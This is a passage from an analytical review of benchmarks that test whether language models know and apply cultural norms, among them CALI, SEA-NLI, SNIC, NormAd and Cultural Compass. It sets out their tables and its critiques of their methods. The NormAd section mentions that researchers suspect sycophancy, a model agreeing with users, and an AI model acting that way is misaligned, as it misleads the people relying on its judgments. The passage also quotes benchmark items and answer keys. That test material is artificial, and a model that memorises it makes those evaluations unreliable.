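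| Label | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| Entails (the hypothesis is true) | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Neutral (undetermined) | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Contradicts (the hypothesis is false) | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Reported annotator agreement on SNLI, a standard NLI dataset, is between 0.6 and 0.8, but SNLI's labels depend less on what a speaker implies. Huang and Yang discarded the 30 percent of CALI's 2,700 pairs on which neither group reached 75 percent agreement. The two groups' majority labels differed on about 30 percent of the remaining pairs.

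Huang and Yang deliberately looked for norms that differ, so the 30 percent figure doesn't measure how often Americans and Indians disagree about ordinary sentences. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, because a pair stayed in the analysis even if only one group's members agreed strongly with each other. For example, if all five Americans chose "neutral" while three Indians chose "entails" and two chose "neutral", the pair would count as a cultural difference. If one of those three Indians had chosen "neutral" instead, it would not.

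To test whether vague wording could explain the differences, Huang and Yang collected labels for 50 ambiguous premises that cultural knowledge doesn't help interpret. The two groups differed on 10 percent of these, so ambiguity probably accounts for only part of the disagreement. The paper gives no separate figure for the NormBank items, which would have allowed a closer comparison.

Most of the differences involve implicatures, but culture can also affect what a word refers to. In one item, Mona is the bride, Pia is her bridesmaid, and "she" did not wear white. An American reader will probably take "she" to be Pia, since American brides traditionally wear white. An Indian reader who expects a bride to wear bright colours has less reason to rule out Mona.

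In another item, from SNLI itself, a boy hits a ball with a bat, and the official answer is that he is playing baseball. In India, the obvious game is cricket. An NLI test can therefore contain an American assumption even if nobody who worked on it was thinking about culture.

### Telling a model which reader to imagine

Huang and Yang tested models on 500 pairs covering 40 behaviours. In one test, the model classified whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "entails" and "does not entail". In the other test, the model selected the more plausible of two hypotheses or rated them equally plausible. Some prompts included instructions to think as someone living in the United States or India and to remember that country's culture.

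| Model | Reader named in the prompt | Entailment, US labels | Entailment, Indian labels | Plausibility, US labels | Plausibility, Indian labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 0.80 | 0.75 | 67.5% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4 | American | 0.80 | 0.71 | 67.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4 | Indian | 0.74 | 0.72 | 56.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 0.74 | 0.72 | 57.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | American | 0.75 | 0.71 | 52.4% | 53.9% |
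| GPT-3.5 | Indian | 0.68 | 0.73 | 45.3% | 46.8% |

Telling GPT-4 to reason as an Indian reader apparently moved it away from American answers without moving it towards Indian ones. Its F1 on the Indian labels fell from 0.75 to 0.72, a difference that could be chance with 500 pairs, and its F1 on the American labels fell by twice as much. The two groups gave the same label on most pairs, so a model that looks for a cultural difference in every pair will change many answers that were already right.

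Five smaller models fine-tuned on existing NLI datasets scored between 0.60 and 0.71, with almost no difference between the American and Indian labels. However, they had no way to adapt to Indian readers.

### Knowing, recognising and using a norm

To find out where GPT-4 went wrong, Huang and Yang tested each level of awareness separately.

In the knowledge task, the model answered 40 questions about customs, such as how much people normally tip in a given country. In the context task, it read a premise and listed the norms involved, and its answer was correct if the list included the norm behind the premise. In the inference task, it was given the norm and judged whether that norm made the hypothesis more likely, less likely, or neither.

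In one inference item, someone chuckles and asks whether a man left a tip of more than ten percent. The hypothesis is that he tipped generously even though he shouldn't have. The model is then given the norm that a typical tip is between 15 and 20 percent. Ten percent is small by that standard, so the hypothesis becomes less likely.

This is defeasible inference as Rudinger and colleagues introduced it, with the norm as the update. CALI also lets the model answer that the update makes no difference, which their classification test does not allow.

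The table gives GPT-4's scores for the five behaviours that Huang and Yang report individually, and for all 40.

| Behaviour | Knows the US norm | Knows the Indian norm | Recognises the norm | Uses the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a tip | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Touching someone's feet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Having a gift registry | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Receiving a first paycheck | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
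| Sharing food | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| All 40 behaviours | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 knew how tipping works in both countries and always recognised when a premise involved it, but still got three in ten of the tipping inferences wrong. Using norms was also the task on which GPT-4 improved least over GPT-3.5. Its score rose only from 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for knowing Indian norms and 0.62 to 0.88 for recognising norms.

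The score of 0.71 is uncertain because Huang and Yang derived the correct answers from differences between the American and Indian ratings, assuming that the norm caused each difference. If a few unusual raters caused it instead, the answer key is wrong and a model that reasons correctly loses a point. No people took the inference task, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The scores for individual behaviours also look noisy, since GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at using the norm for four of the five behaviours in the table.

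The Indian labels also come from just 35 people who do paid tasks in English, and they can't represent a country of more than a billion. Customs differ by class, age and gender, and a majority vote hides the minority's reading. Huang and Yang accept this and do not claim that the differences hold for other Americans or Indians. They recommend CALI for studying how norms affect language and caution against treating it as a record of either country's norms.

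### Comparing norms for the same situation

CALI began with known differences between cultures. *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment* (CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues, 2023) looked for new ones by comparing Chinese and American advice on similar situations. The American advice came from Social Chemistry 101 and the Chinese advice from Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site.

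Their method has five steps:

1. They translated the American situations into Chinese and searched Zhihu for related questions.
2. XLM-R, a multilingual language model, converted each situation and question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program paired those whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.895, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This produced 3,069 pairs.
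3. GPT-3 extracted rules of thumb from the most popular answer to each Zhihu question.
4. GPT-3 chose the Chinese rule most relevant to an American rule, labelled how the two were related, and explained why.
5. Three people with at least ten years' experience of both cultures checked and corrected the results.

The last step was essential because GPT-3 had the relation wrong in 38 percent of cases. In the corrected dataset, 35 percent of the pairs are entailments, 14 percent are contradictions and 51 percent have no relation. Many of the pairs with no relation describe mismatched situations, since only about 80 of the 100 pairs sampled were about the same thing.

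"Entailment" is looser here than in ordinary NLI. It means both rules express a similar attitude, as when an American rule and a Chinese rule both disapprove of being jealous of your best friend. "Contradiction" means the attitudes are opposed. For example, when a student tells the teacher that a classmate cheated, the American rule is that it's wrong to be a tattle-tale, while the Chinese rule is that reporting the cheat is not wrong.

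Some of these contradictions may not be cultural. Social Chemistry 101 often lists conflicting rules for one situation, and many Americans would also report someone for cheating. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using only the most popular Zhihu answer hides disagreement within China. Their checkers watched for this, but comparing pairs of American rules would have shown how many contradictions to expect within one culture.

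Norms that allow exceptions cause another difficulty. A worked example in the instructions to GPT-3 pairs the American rule that you should attend your friend's wedding with the Chinese rule that your friend will understand if you can't. The example labels these a contradiction, but the American rule is a default and the Chinese rule is an exception to it. Most Americans would probably accept both.

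The researchers then tested whether models could label the relation and explain it. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. In the last column, a correct label counts only if the explanation was also close enough to the reference explanation, as measured by two automatic scores.

| Model | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on this dataset | 54.5 | 43.1 |
| T5, fine-tuned on a general NLI dataset with explanations | 33.5 | 1.1 |
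| Flan-T5, given ten examples | 25.9 | 7.1 |

Training on about 2,000 pairs of norms worked much better than training on about 549,000 general examples. Three people with experience of both cultures also preferred the norm-trained model's explanations in 73 percent of cases, and those of the model trained on general examples in 11 percent. Both were small T5 models with 3 billion parameters, and a current model would probably do much better.

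Giving a model the reference explanation along with the two norms raised its accuracy from 53.4 to 96.1 percent. CH-Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are good. But an explanation that describes one norm as disapproving and the other as neutral almost reveals the label, so a high score is unsurprising.

Chinese and American norms contradicted each other slightly more often in situations involving separation, family quarrels or loss of family ties. This fits earlier research suggesting that people in China distinguish more sharply between their own circle and outsiders. The effects are tiny, with coefficients of 0.06 or 0.07, and the sources differ in more than nationality. Over 80 percent of Zhihu's users have a degree, and the site is subject to censorship.

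### Local knowledge in Southeast Asia

*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a more recent dataset, tests inference in eight countries: Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall. A reader who knows that Golden Pillow is a variety of durian will reject the hypothesis that he bought bedding.

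Like most of the others, this item depends on a fact rather than a norm. The topics come from Wikipedia pages on subjects such as landmarks, food, musical instruments and companies. SEA-NLI therefore mainly tests whether a model has the local knowledge behind a sentence. Social expectations matter only occasionally, as in an item about wearing a Scout uniform to a Thai ordination ceremony.

GPT-5.2 wrote the premises and hypotheses under rules meant to remove easy clues, such as a ban on making contradictions by adding "not". A simple classifier then tried to predict each item's label from the words alone, and DeBERTa-v3, an NLI model with little knowledge of the region, tried to solve the item normally. GPT-5.2 rewrote any item that either model got right, for up to four rounds.

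Items that passed in the first round form the normal set of 1,443, and the rewritten ones the hard set of 717. Many hard items don't mention the custom or object they depend on. In one, a customer at a street cart selling grilled food from Isan, a region of Thailand, asks for extra crunchy greens and ginger. The hypothesis is that the customer asked for cabbage and ginger. The answer is "entailment", but recognizing this requires knowing what usually comes with this food.

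Each item comes in English and a local language (Tamil for Singapore). The table shows weighted F1, the average of the three labels' F1 scores, with common labels given more weight.

| Model | Normal, local language | Normal, English | Hard, local language | Hard, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.5 | 89.7 | 81.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 78.7 | 77.5 |
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.9 | 80.6 |
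| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87.2 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.5 | 80.6 | 32.4 | 64.0 |
| Average of all 17 models | 81.9 | 84.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 |

SEA-LION models are existing models adapted for Southeast Asia. The adapted 32-billion-parameter Qwen had the best local-language score on the hard set, just ahead of Gemini and three points ahead of GPT-5.4, though Llama 3.3 did better in English.

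Asking each item in both English and the local language helps show why a model fails. Llama 3.1 8B answered 31 percent of items correctly in English but not in the local language, so it often failed to understand the language. GPT-5.4 did this on only 5 percent, but it got 9 percent wrong in both languages. Chomphooyod and colleagues count errors in both languages as missing cultural knowledge. However, a model could also be marked wrong in both because it knew the fact but reasoned badly, or because the answer key was wrong.

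Adding cultural information to the prompt gives a better test of their explanation. These are the scores for Gemma 3 27B:

| Prompt | Normal, local language | Normal, English | Hard, local language | Hard, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.2 | 87.1 | 76.9 | 76.5 |
| Names the culture | 87.1 | 87.9 | 76.4 | 76.0 |
| Names the culture and summarises the topic | 90.0 | 91.5 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
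| Names the culture and asks for reasoning first | 84.6 | 86.1 | 75.7 | 76.2 |

As in CALI, naming the culture made little difference. A summary of the topic helped on the normal set, which suggests that some errors there came from missing facts. On the hard set, the gains were only 0.7 and 1.6 points, though the summary should have helped at least as much there if missing facts were also the main problem. Either the summaries often lacked the fact that mattered, or Gemma could not connect it to the sentence.

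Asking for reasoning did not help on its own. Chomphooyod and colleagues found that it made the adapted version of Gemma answer "neutral" more often, because the model looked for matching words and treated any difference in wording as missing information. Readers may also disagree about what counts as neutral. The researchers say that a Scout uniform at a Sunday ordination contradicts the premise because it would be highly unusual, but some readers may call it neutral because it could still happen.

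The human checks were thorough for some countries but not others. Twenty-seven native speakers reviewed the data, but only one checked the final 331 items from the Philippines, so no majority vote was possible. Cambodia has only 65 items, too few for a reliable score. The length of a hypothesis also still gives a clue to its label in the hard set, where a rule that guesses from length alone scores 54.

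### Which mug someone means

A norm can also determine which object a speaker means. Suppose someone in a shared kitchen asks for "a mug" when one mug is clean and two have old coffee in them. They mean the clean one if they want a drink, but probably a dirty one if they are washing up.

Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, built a test of such cases called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context). It covers seven norms for tasks such as serving, cleaning and cooking, and two conflicts between norms, such as whether to clear away a hazard before a dirty item. SNIC doesn't compare cultures, but it tests the same inference from an unstated norm to what a speaker means.

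The team first wrote 120 scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker wanted. They kept only the 51 scenes in which the object the norm predicted got the most votes or tied for the most. In the other 69, another choice got more votes, so the norms predicted people's choices less well than the team had expected.

Even in the 51 scenes, only half of the responses named just the expected object. Another 34 percent named it along with other objects, and 16 percent left it out. Agreement between people ranged from slightly below chance to a kappa of 0.22. The team then used a program to generate 9,000 scenes from the 51 by changing details such as the objects and rooms, with no further human check.

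Models received each scene as a description and as a formal list of its objects and their properties. In one condition, they also received the list of norms.

| Model | Without the norms | With the norms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.6% | 75.5% |
| Average of 12 models | about 44% | 70.5% |

Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lack knowledge of these norms but can follow them when told. The evidence supports the second claim well, at least for the stronger models, but the first is doubtful because GPT-4.1 surely knows that people don't serve drinks in dirty mugs. It may not have recognised that the norm applied, or it may have treated another object as also reasonable, as many of the human participants did. Asking the models about the norms separately, as Huang and Yang did, would have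 helped distinguish these explanations.

### The gap between knowing and using a norm since 2023

No current model seems to have a published score on CALI's three diagnostic tasks. The closest recent test, from *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026), measures separately whether a model can infer a user's culture and whether its responses reflect that culture. The test uses units of measurement because, unlike norms, they usually have a fixed answer in each country.

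In one test, a model reads a conversation with clues about where the user lives, such as a French shop or phone number. It then answers a question about a picture, such as what the temperature is. The answer should be in Celsius for a French user and in Fahrenheit for an American. The model must also name the user's country in response to a separate prompt.

With one clue, the best model in each family named the country correctly about 80 percent of the time, and with two it was almost always right. The same models chose the right unit much less often. When prompted to work out the user's background before answering, the best reasoning models chose the right unit at least as often as they named the right country, but smaller models still did not.

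The gap persisted in these models, but the larger ones could mostly close it when prompted to use what they had inferred. The test covered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a model built for fast replies, and open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

Choosing units also takes less reasoning than applying norms. Once a model has identified a user as American, it only has to recall that Americans use Fahrenheit. SNIC's norms are similarly direct, since a rule to serve drinks in clean mugs almost settles which mug to use. This may explain why GPT-4.1 did nearly perfectly when given the norms, while GPT-4 still failed on many CALI inferences. A model that knows Americans tip 15 to 20 percent must still work out why someone's friends are laughing. GPT-4.1 is also newer, so general improvement in models could account for part of the contrast.

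CALI's high knowledge scores also need a qualification, because its 40 questions concern customs that researchers or internet users had already written about, and a model can answer them without knowing how strongly people hold a norm. Eriksson and colleagues found that newer models understate the differences between countries, but could not tell whether the models lacked the information or the prompts failed to elicit it. Prompting in the local language removed 22 to 69 percent of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model, but in a closer check the added variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. Models may therefore know some of what they seem to lack when prompted in English.

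## Testing whether models apply a culture's norms

Researchers can also use norm banks to test how models behave. NormAd describes what someone did and asks a model whether it was acceptable, while Cultural Compass asks a model for help as an ordinary user would and checks whether the response breaks a recorded norm. Both use the same set of norms.

### How NormAd turns etiquette into stories

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide that several Australian organisations launched to teach the Australian public about other cultures. The guide's writers interview people from each community, and community experts, religious leaders and academics review the results. *NORMAD* sorts the guide's etiquette pages for 75 countries into basic etiquette, eating, visiting and gift-giving.

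For each country and category, GPT-4 Turbo wrote nine short stories, three for each of three labels. For each story, it also wrote a rule of thumb and a "value", a more abstract principle behind the rule.

| Label | Country | Rule of thumb | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (follows the rule) | India | Pass objects with the right hand or both hands | Alice offers Mark a plate of food with her right hand |
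| No (breaks the rule) | Egypt | Leave a little food on your plate to signify abundance and show appreciation | Michael eagerly finishes everything on his plate |
| Neutral (does neither) | Mexico | It is okay to compliment the food whatever you think of it | Alex offers some of his lunch to a friend who turns up unexpectedly |

For the neutral stories, the team used a norm from a different part of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which sorts countries into eight cultural groups. The stories never mention a nationality, place or tradition, or hint that someone has made a mistake. Each ends by asking whether the person's action was socially acceptable.

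GPT-4 checked the stories against their rules over three rounds and rewrote those that didn't fit. After further checks, 2,633 stories remained. Three crowd workers reviewed each story in a sample of 300, and a majority agreed with the label 87 percent of the time. If that sample is representative, roughly one in eight labels in the full set is open to dispute.

### One story with three amounts of help

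A model judges each story with three different amounts of help. For Michael and his empty plate, it receives one of the following:

- **Country:** "Egypt".
- **Country and value:** "Egypt", with "respect and appreciation for the host's effort in meal preparation and presentation".
- **Rule of thumb:** the rule about leaving a little food, without the country's name.

The right answer is "no" every time. Many readers would first answer "yes", since finishing a meal is a compliment to the cook in much of the world. Each kind of help adds information that should weaken that judgment.

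A model given the rule only has to compare the story with one sentence, while a model given only the country has to know the norm, recognise that it applies, and use it, which are the three levels that CALI separates. The value is meant to make the task easier than the country alone does, but here it could mislead, because a guest who wants to show appreciation for the host's cooking might well finish the food. GPT-3.5 made this mistake on a similar story about a guest called Chris. It judged the empty plate acceptable when it was given a value about respecting the host's traditions, and unacceptable when it was given the rule.

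### The published scores

These are percent accuracies from the published paper. Answering "yes" to everything would score about 36.

| | Rule of thumb | Country and value | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6 | 91.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 62 | 51 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 | 59 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.3 | 47 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69 | 63 | 55 |

According to the paper's abstract, the best models score below 82 percent when they are shown the rule. This figure excludes GPT-4, which may have had an unfair advantage because it helped write the stories.

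The human figures come from small groups. Two graduate students from India judged 480 stories when given the rule. When given the country and value, three students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country, 36 in all. Their score of 33 out of 36 is well above any model's, even allowing for chance. But these students answered only for the culture they grew up in, while the models answered for 75 countries, which Rao, Yerukola and colleagues say most people could not do.

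Models judged acceptable actions much more accurately than unacceptable ones. Given only the country, the five best models averaged 75 percent on acceptable actions and 43 percent on unacceptable ones. The team suspects sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A simpler explanation is that most everyday actions are acceptable, so a model that doesn't know the relevant norm is most likely to be right if it answers "yes". The gap shrank from 32 points to 9 when the models were shown the rule, as we would expect if missing knowledge caused most of it.

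Gift-giving was the hardest category, and most models did poorly on it even when given the rule. The rules often concern the number or colour of gifts and how they are given. In one story, Anna brings her host 11 roses, and the rule is to give an odd number of flowers but avoid 13. GPT-3.5 was given this rule and still called her gift unacceptable. In another, a guest politely protests that a present is too kind and accepts it when the host insists. The rule requires exactly this, but GPT-3.5 again answered "no", so both errors came from failing to apply the rule rather than from missing cultural knowledge.

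### Scores for models of 2026

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, ran NormAd on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used a corrected version with 2,615 stories, including 219 neutral ones that NormAd's creators had rewritten. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the models. The last three columns leave out the neutral stories and are calculated from the audit's separate scores for each label.

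| Model | All: rule | All: country and value | All: country | Yes/No: rule | Yes/No: country and value | Yes/No: country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8 | 71.5 | 65.3 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5 | 62.6 | 55.9 | 97 | 86 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.6 | 62.2 | 56.4 | 97 | 89 | 81 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.5 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 95 | 87 | 79 |

Comparisons with the original paper are rough. Mistral 7B's score with the rule is 7 points lower here than in the original test, though the other two scores are within 3 points.

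The country-only scores on all stories, which seem to have hardly improved since GPT-4, are misleading because they include the neutral stories. A neutral label means that one particular rule does not apply to the story, but a model given only the country is never shown that rule. In one neutral story, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The hidden rule is about dressing neatly. The model is given the story and the word "Peru", and must answer "yes", "no" or "neither". A sensible reader would judge Maria's manners and answer "yes" or "no", and either answer would be marked wrong.

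When given only the country, Gemini got none of the 797 neutral stories right, and GPT-5.6 Luna got 1 percent of them right. A model that never answers "neither" can score at most 69.5 percent, so Gemini's 65.3 percent is close to that maximum. On the stories that a model can answer from the country alone, Gemini was right 94 percent of the time.

GPT-5.6 Luna did much worse on those stories, and the bias towards "yes" explains most of the difference. Given only the country, it recognised 97 percent of the acceptable actions but only 62 percent of the unacceptable ones, almost the same as Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. Gemini recognised 96 and 91 percent. Gemini always reasons before it answers, but Singh and colleagues had switched reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Luna. When they had it write a short rationale first, its accuracy given only the country rose by just 0.3 points, though longer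 reasoning might have helped more.

Some of the bias may also come from the labels. In one story set in the United Kingdom, Alice confirms the time of a visit and arrives ten minutes late. The label is "no", but many British hosts would not mind, and a model's "yes" answer may reflect this.

Gifts were the hardest category on average across the seven models at every level of help, but the models varied widely. Of 22 Latin American stories in which someone makes a mistake with a gift, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 19 and Gemini accepted one.

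In the original tests, the best models did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones. The audit's country-only averages were also higher for English-speaking countries (55 percent) than for African and Islamic ones (50 percent), but the margins of error overlap. The averages were highest for Confucian countries (58 percent) and lowest for Latin America (49 percent).

### Recognising that a norm does not apply

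When the model can see the rule, the neutral stories test whether it notices that a norm is irrelevant, which few other datasets test. The experiments on δ-SOCIAL left this out. With the rule, the students in the original study got 98 percent of the neutral stories right, while Gemini 3.8 Flash got 84 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna got 72 percent.

Part of this gap arises because the question never explains what "neither" means. Singh and colleagues added one sentence telling the models to choose it if the rule does not apply. The seven models' average score on neutral stories rose from 47 to 80 percent, and both commercial models reached about 87 percent. But the models also began to answer "neither" where a rule did apply, and their accuracy on the other stories fell from 92 to 79 percent. A vaguer sentence, which only allowed "neither" for unclear cases, raised the neutral score to 66 percent.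 Much of the original weakness therefore came from the models choosing "neither" too rarely.

The audit also split the question in two, asking separately whether the rule bears on the action and whether the action is acceptable. It scores each with Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For relevance, sensitivity is the share of irrelevant rules that the model labels irrelevant, and specificity is the share of relevant rules that it labels relevant. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. When shown the rule, both commercial models scored 0.81 on relevance. When given only the country, Gemini fell to 0.15 and GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.11, as expected if the question is nearly unanswerable without the rule. Their acceptability scores fell much less, from 0.96 or 0.97 to 0.88 for Gemini and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

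A rule is equally relevant to a story whether the person in it follows or breaks the rule. Yet the five small models labeled the rule irrelevant more often when the person broke it, by an average of 38 percentage points. For the two commercial models, the difference was under one point. The small models apparently did not distinguish whether a rule applied from whether the person behaved well.

### What NormAd leaves out

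NormAd's stories are all in English, and a model may do worse in the language of the culture it is judging. *AfriNORM* (2026) tests knowledge of Yorùbá norms in both English and Yorùbá. GPT-5 was right 98.5 percent of the time in English and 89.2 percent in Yorùbá, while Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 85.9 to 52.3 percent. The percentages imply a pilot set of only about 65 questions, so GPT-5's drop amounts to six questions.

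The Cultural Atlas also describes only each country's dominant customs. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues acknowledge that this misses differences between regions and social classes. PACT, which reuses NormAd's stories, takes up this problem.

Finally, people rarely ask a chatbot to judge whether someone else's behaviour is polite. A traveller is more likely to ask what to bring to dinner, and a model that can correctly judge whether 11 roses are an acceptable gift may not warn her against bringing 13.

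### Whether multiple-choice answers predict free ones

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, asked five models about the same topics in four formats. In the closed format, the model chose from a survey's options, and in the reversed format, it chose from the same options in the opposite order. In the two open formats, the model gave its opinion of a statement in its own words, with either an instruction to take a clear stance or an invitation to express itself freely. The prompts told the model to answer as a married, well-educated 52-year-old man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States.

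The order of the options alone could change the answer. Answering as a man from Berlin, GPT-4o rated the importance of God in his life at 6 out of 10. When 10 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", it chose 8, which corresponds to a 3 on the original scale.

The team compared the answers with real results from the World Values Survey, using ten questions. For a question with a numerical scale, the score is

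1 − |model's answer − survey's answer| / (number of options − 1)

so a near miss earns partial credit. These are the average scores, in percent, for the closed format and the freest one, with prompts in English:

| Model | Germany, closed | Germany, free | US, closed | US, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4 | 68.9 | 76.0 | 73.9 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 75.0 | 46.7 | 75.8 |
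| Mistral Large 2 | 55.6 | 68.0 | 46.7 | 44.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 73.8 |

Models' scores on closed questions poorly predict their scores on free-response questions. Llama 3.3 tied for last on the closed American questions but came first on the free-response ones. DeepSeek-R1 led by 14 points on the closed German questions but had no lead when the models answered freely.

Kabir and colleagues go further and conclude that models match a culture better when they answer freely. The evidence for this is weaker. They count how often each format gave a model its best score, and the closed format did so in 13 to 33 percent of cases, depending on the measure and language. With four formats, chance would give 25 percent. In the table, the free answers average about six points higher, but on only ten questions. The Bangladesh results don't help settle this, because 15 of the 20 scores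 for Bengali prompts are identical to English scores one column to the left, which looks like a copying error.

The formats also use different questions. In the closed format, the model rates how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, while in the open format it gives an opinion on the statement "Abortion is always justifiable". Someone who would choose 7 on the scale could consistently reject the statement, so some of the inconsistency comes from the questions rather than the models.

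Other studies have found the same instability. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (Röttger et al., 2024) reports that models gave substantively different answers to a political questionnaire when they didn't have to pick an option. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether a model's match with a culture is stable, carries over from one set of issues to another, and can be reliably steered with prompts. It found serious limitations in survey-based tests.

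These studies concern values and political opinions, on which a model may have no settled answer. Etiquette could be different, since a model that has learned the Egyptian custom could report it as a fact in either format. The closest evidence is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that a model's free-form advice on a quarrel often implied a different verdict from the label it gave. No one seems to have published a direct test for NormAd, which would give the same models the same norms in both formats.

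### Cultural Compass and the norms for an AI's own conduct

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-ended test based on NormAd's norms. It starts with a scheme for describing any norm along six dimensions. The table applies the scheme to the Egyptian norm about leaving food and to a Canadian norm against bringing up personal wealth, relationships or politics uninvited.

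| Dimension | What it records | Leaving food (Egypt) | Respecting privacy (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural context | The society that holds the norm | Egypt | Canada |
| Situational context | Whether it holds generally or in certain situations | Certain situations (meals at a host's home) | Certain situations (personal conversations) |
| Interactional context | Whether it governs people, an AI's dealings with a user, or both | People | Both |
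| Domain of conduct | Behaviour, belief or language | Behaviour | Language |
| Mode of articulation | Whether it states a practice or gives a command | States a practice | Both |
| Basis of adherence | Law or informal pressure | Informal pressure | Informal pressure |

The categories are not always easy to apply. For example, the team labels a Chilean norm as general even though it depends on the situation, since people may arrive late to social gatherings but should be on time for business meetings.

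The main addition to earlier norm banks is the interactional context, which distinguishes norms between people from norms between people and AI. Norms between people matter to a chatbot because its advice can lead a user to break them. For example, a visitor to Egypt who follows its advice to finish their plate out of politeness will seem rude. Norms between people and AI govern the chatbot's own behaviour, such as its tone and politeness. A chatbot that asked a Canadian user about their salary for no reason would break a privacy norm.

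Some norms, such as those about table manners, do not yet apply to chatbots. Where a norm applies to both people and chatbots, people may hold an AI to a different standard. Cheng and colleagues suggest, for example, that users may expect more deference from an AI than from another person, and they acknowledge that existing datasets contain few norms for how an AI should behave. NormAd's norms describe how people treat one another, and the Cultural Atlas does not cover what Canadians expect of a chatbot.

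### From a recorded norm to a violation rate

The test has four steps:

1. **Write the prompts.** The team generates 40 prompts for each norm, from four kinds of request, five scenarios, and two versions that do or do not name the country. The requests are for a recommendation, a point of view, a piece of writing or an explanation.
2. **Collect the responses.** Each model answers each prompt once.
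3. **Find the relevant norms.** An LLM judge receives the prompt and a list of norms, and picks out those that apply. It does this separately for norms between people and norms for the AI.
4. **Look for violations.** A second LLM judge reads the response with the selected norms. For norms between people, it decides whether the response encourages or justifies breaking one. For norms for the AI, it decides whether the response itself breaks one.

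Two of the five scenarios concern norms between people. In one, the user challenges or breaks the norm, and in the other, the user asks for something that requires the model to be aware of it. Two more concern norms for the AI, with a prompt that either tempts the model to break the norm or requires the model to uphold it. The fifth is a control in which the norm is irrelevant.

A user's own norm violation does not count against the model. If someone writes that they always clear their plate in Cairo, the judge should record a violation only if the response encourages them to continue.

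The team tested three models in May and June 2025. The table shows the share of violations.

| Model | Between people, no country named | Between people, country named | For the AI, no country named | For the AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country lowered Gemini's violation rate for interpersonal norms by 6 points, left GPT-4o's unchanged and raised Claude's by 3. Not knowing the user's location probably didn't cause most violations, since all three models should then have improved.

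The figures for prompts that don't name a country are hard to interpret. If a user asks whether to finish their plate at a friend's house without saying where, "yes" is a reasonable default answer. But if the prompt was written with Egypt in mind, that answer breaks the norm against finishing the plate. That norm, in turn, may not hold in an Egyptian restaurant.

All three models had lower rates for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. The models may have learned less about East Asian norms, but a judge with the same gaps could also produce this pattern by misreading the norms or the responses.

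### What the violation rates can show

Cheng and colleagues present the results as a demonstration and have not checked the judges against human experts. The paper also doesn't identify the model that served as judge. The effect of judging errors is easy to work out. Let v be the true violation rate, s the share of real violations that the judges catch, and f the share of acceptable responses that they wrongly flag. Then

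reported rate = s × v + f × (1 − v)

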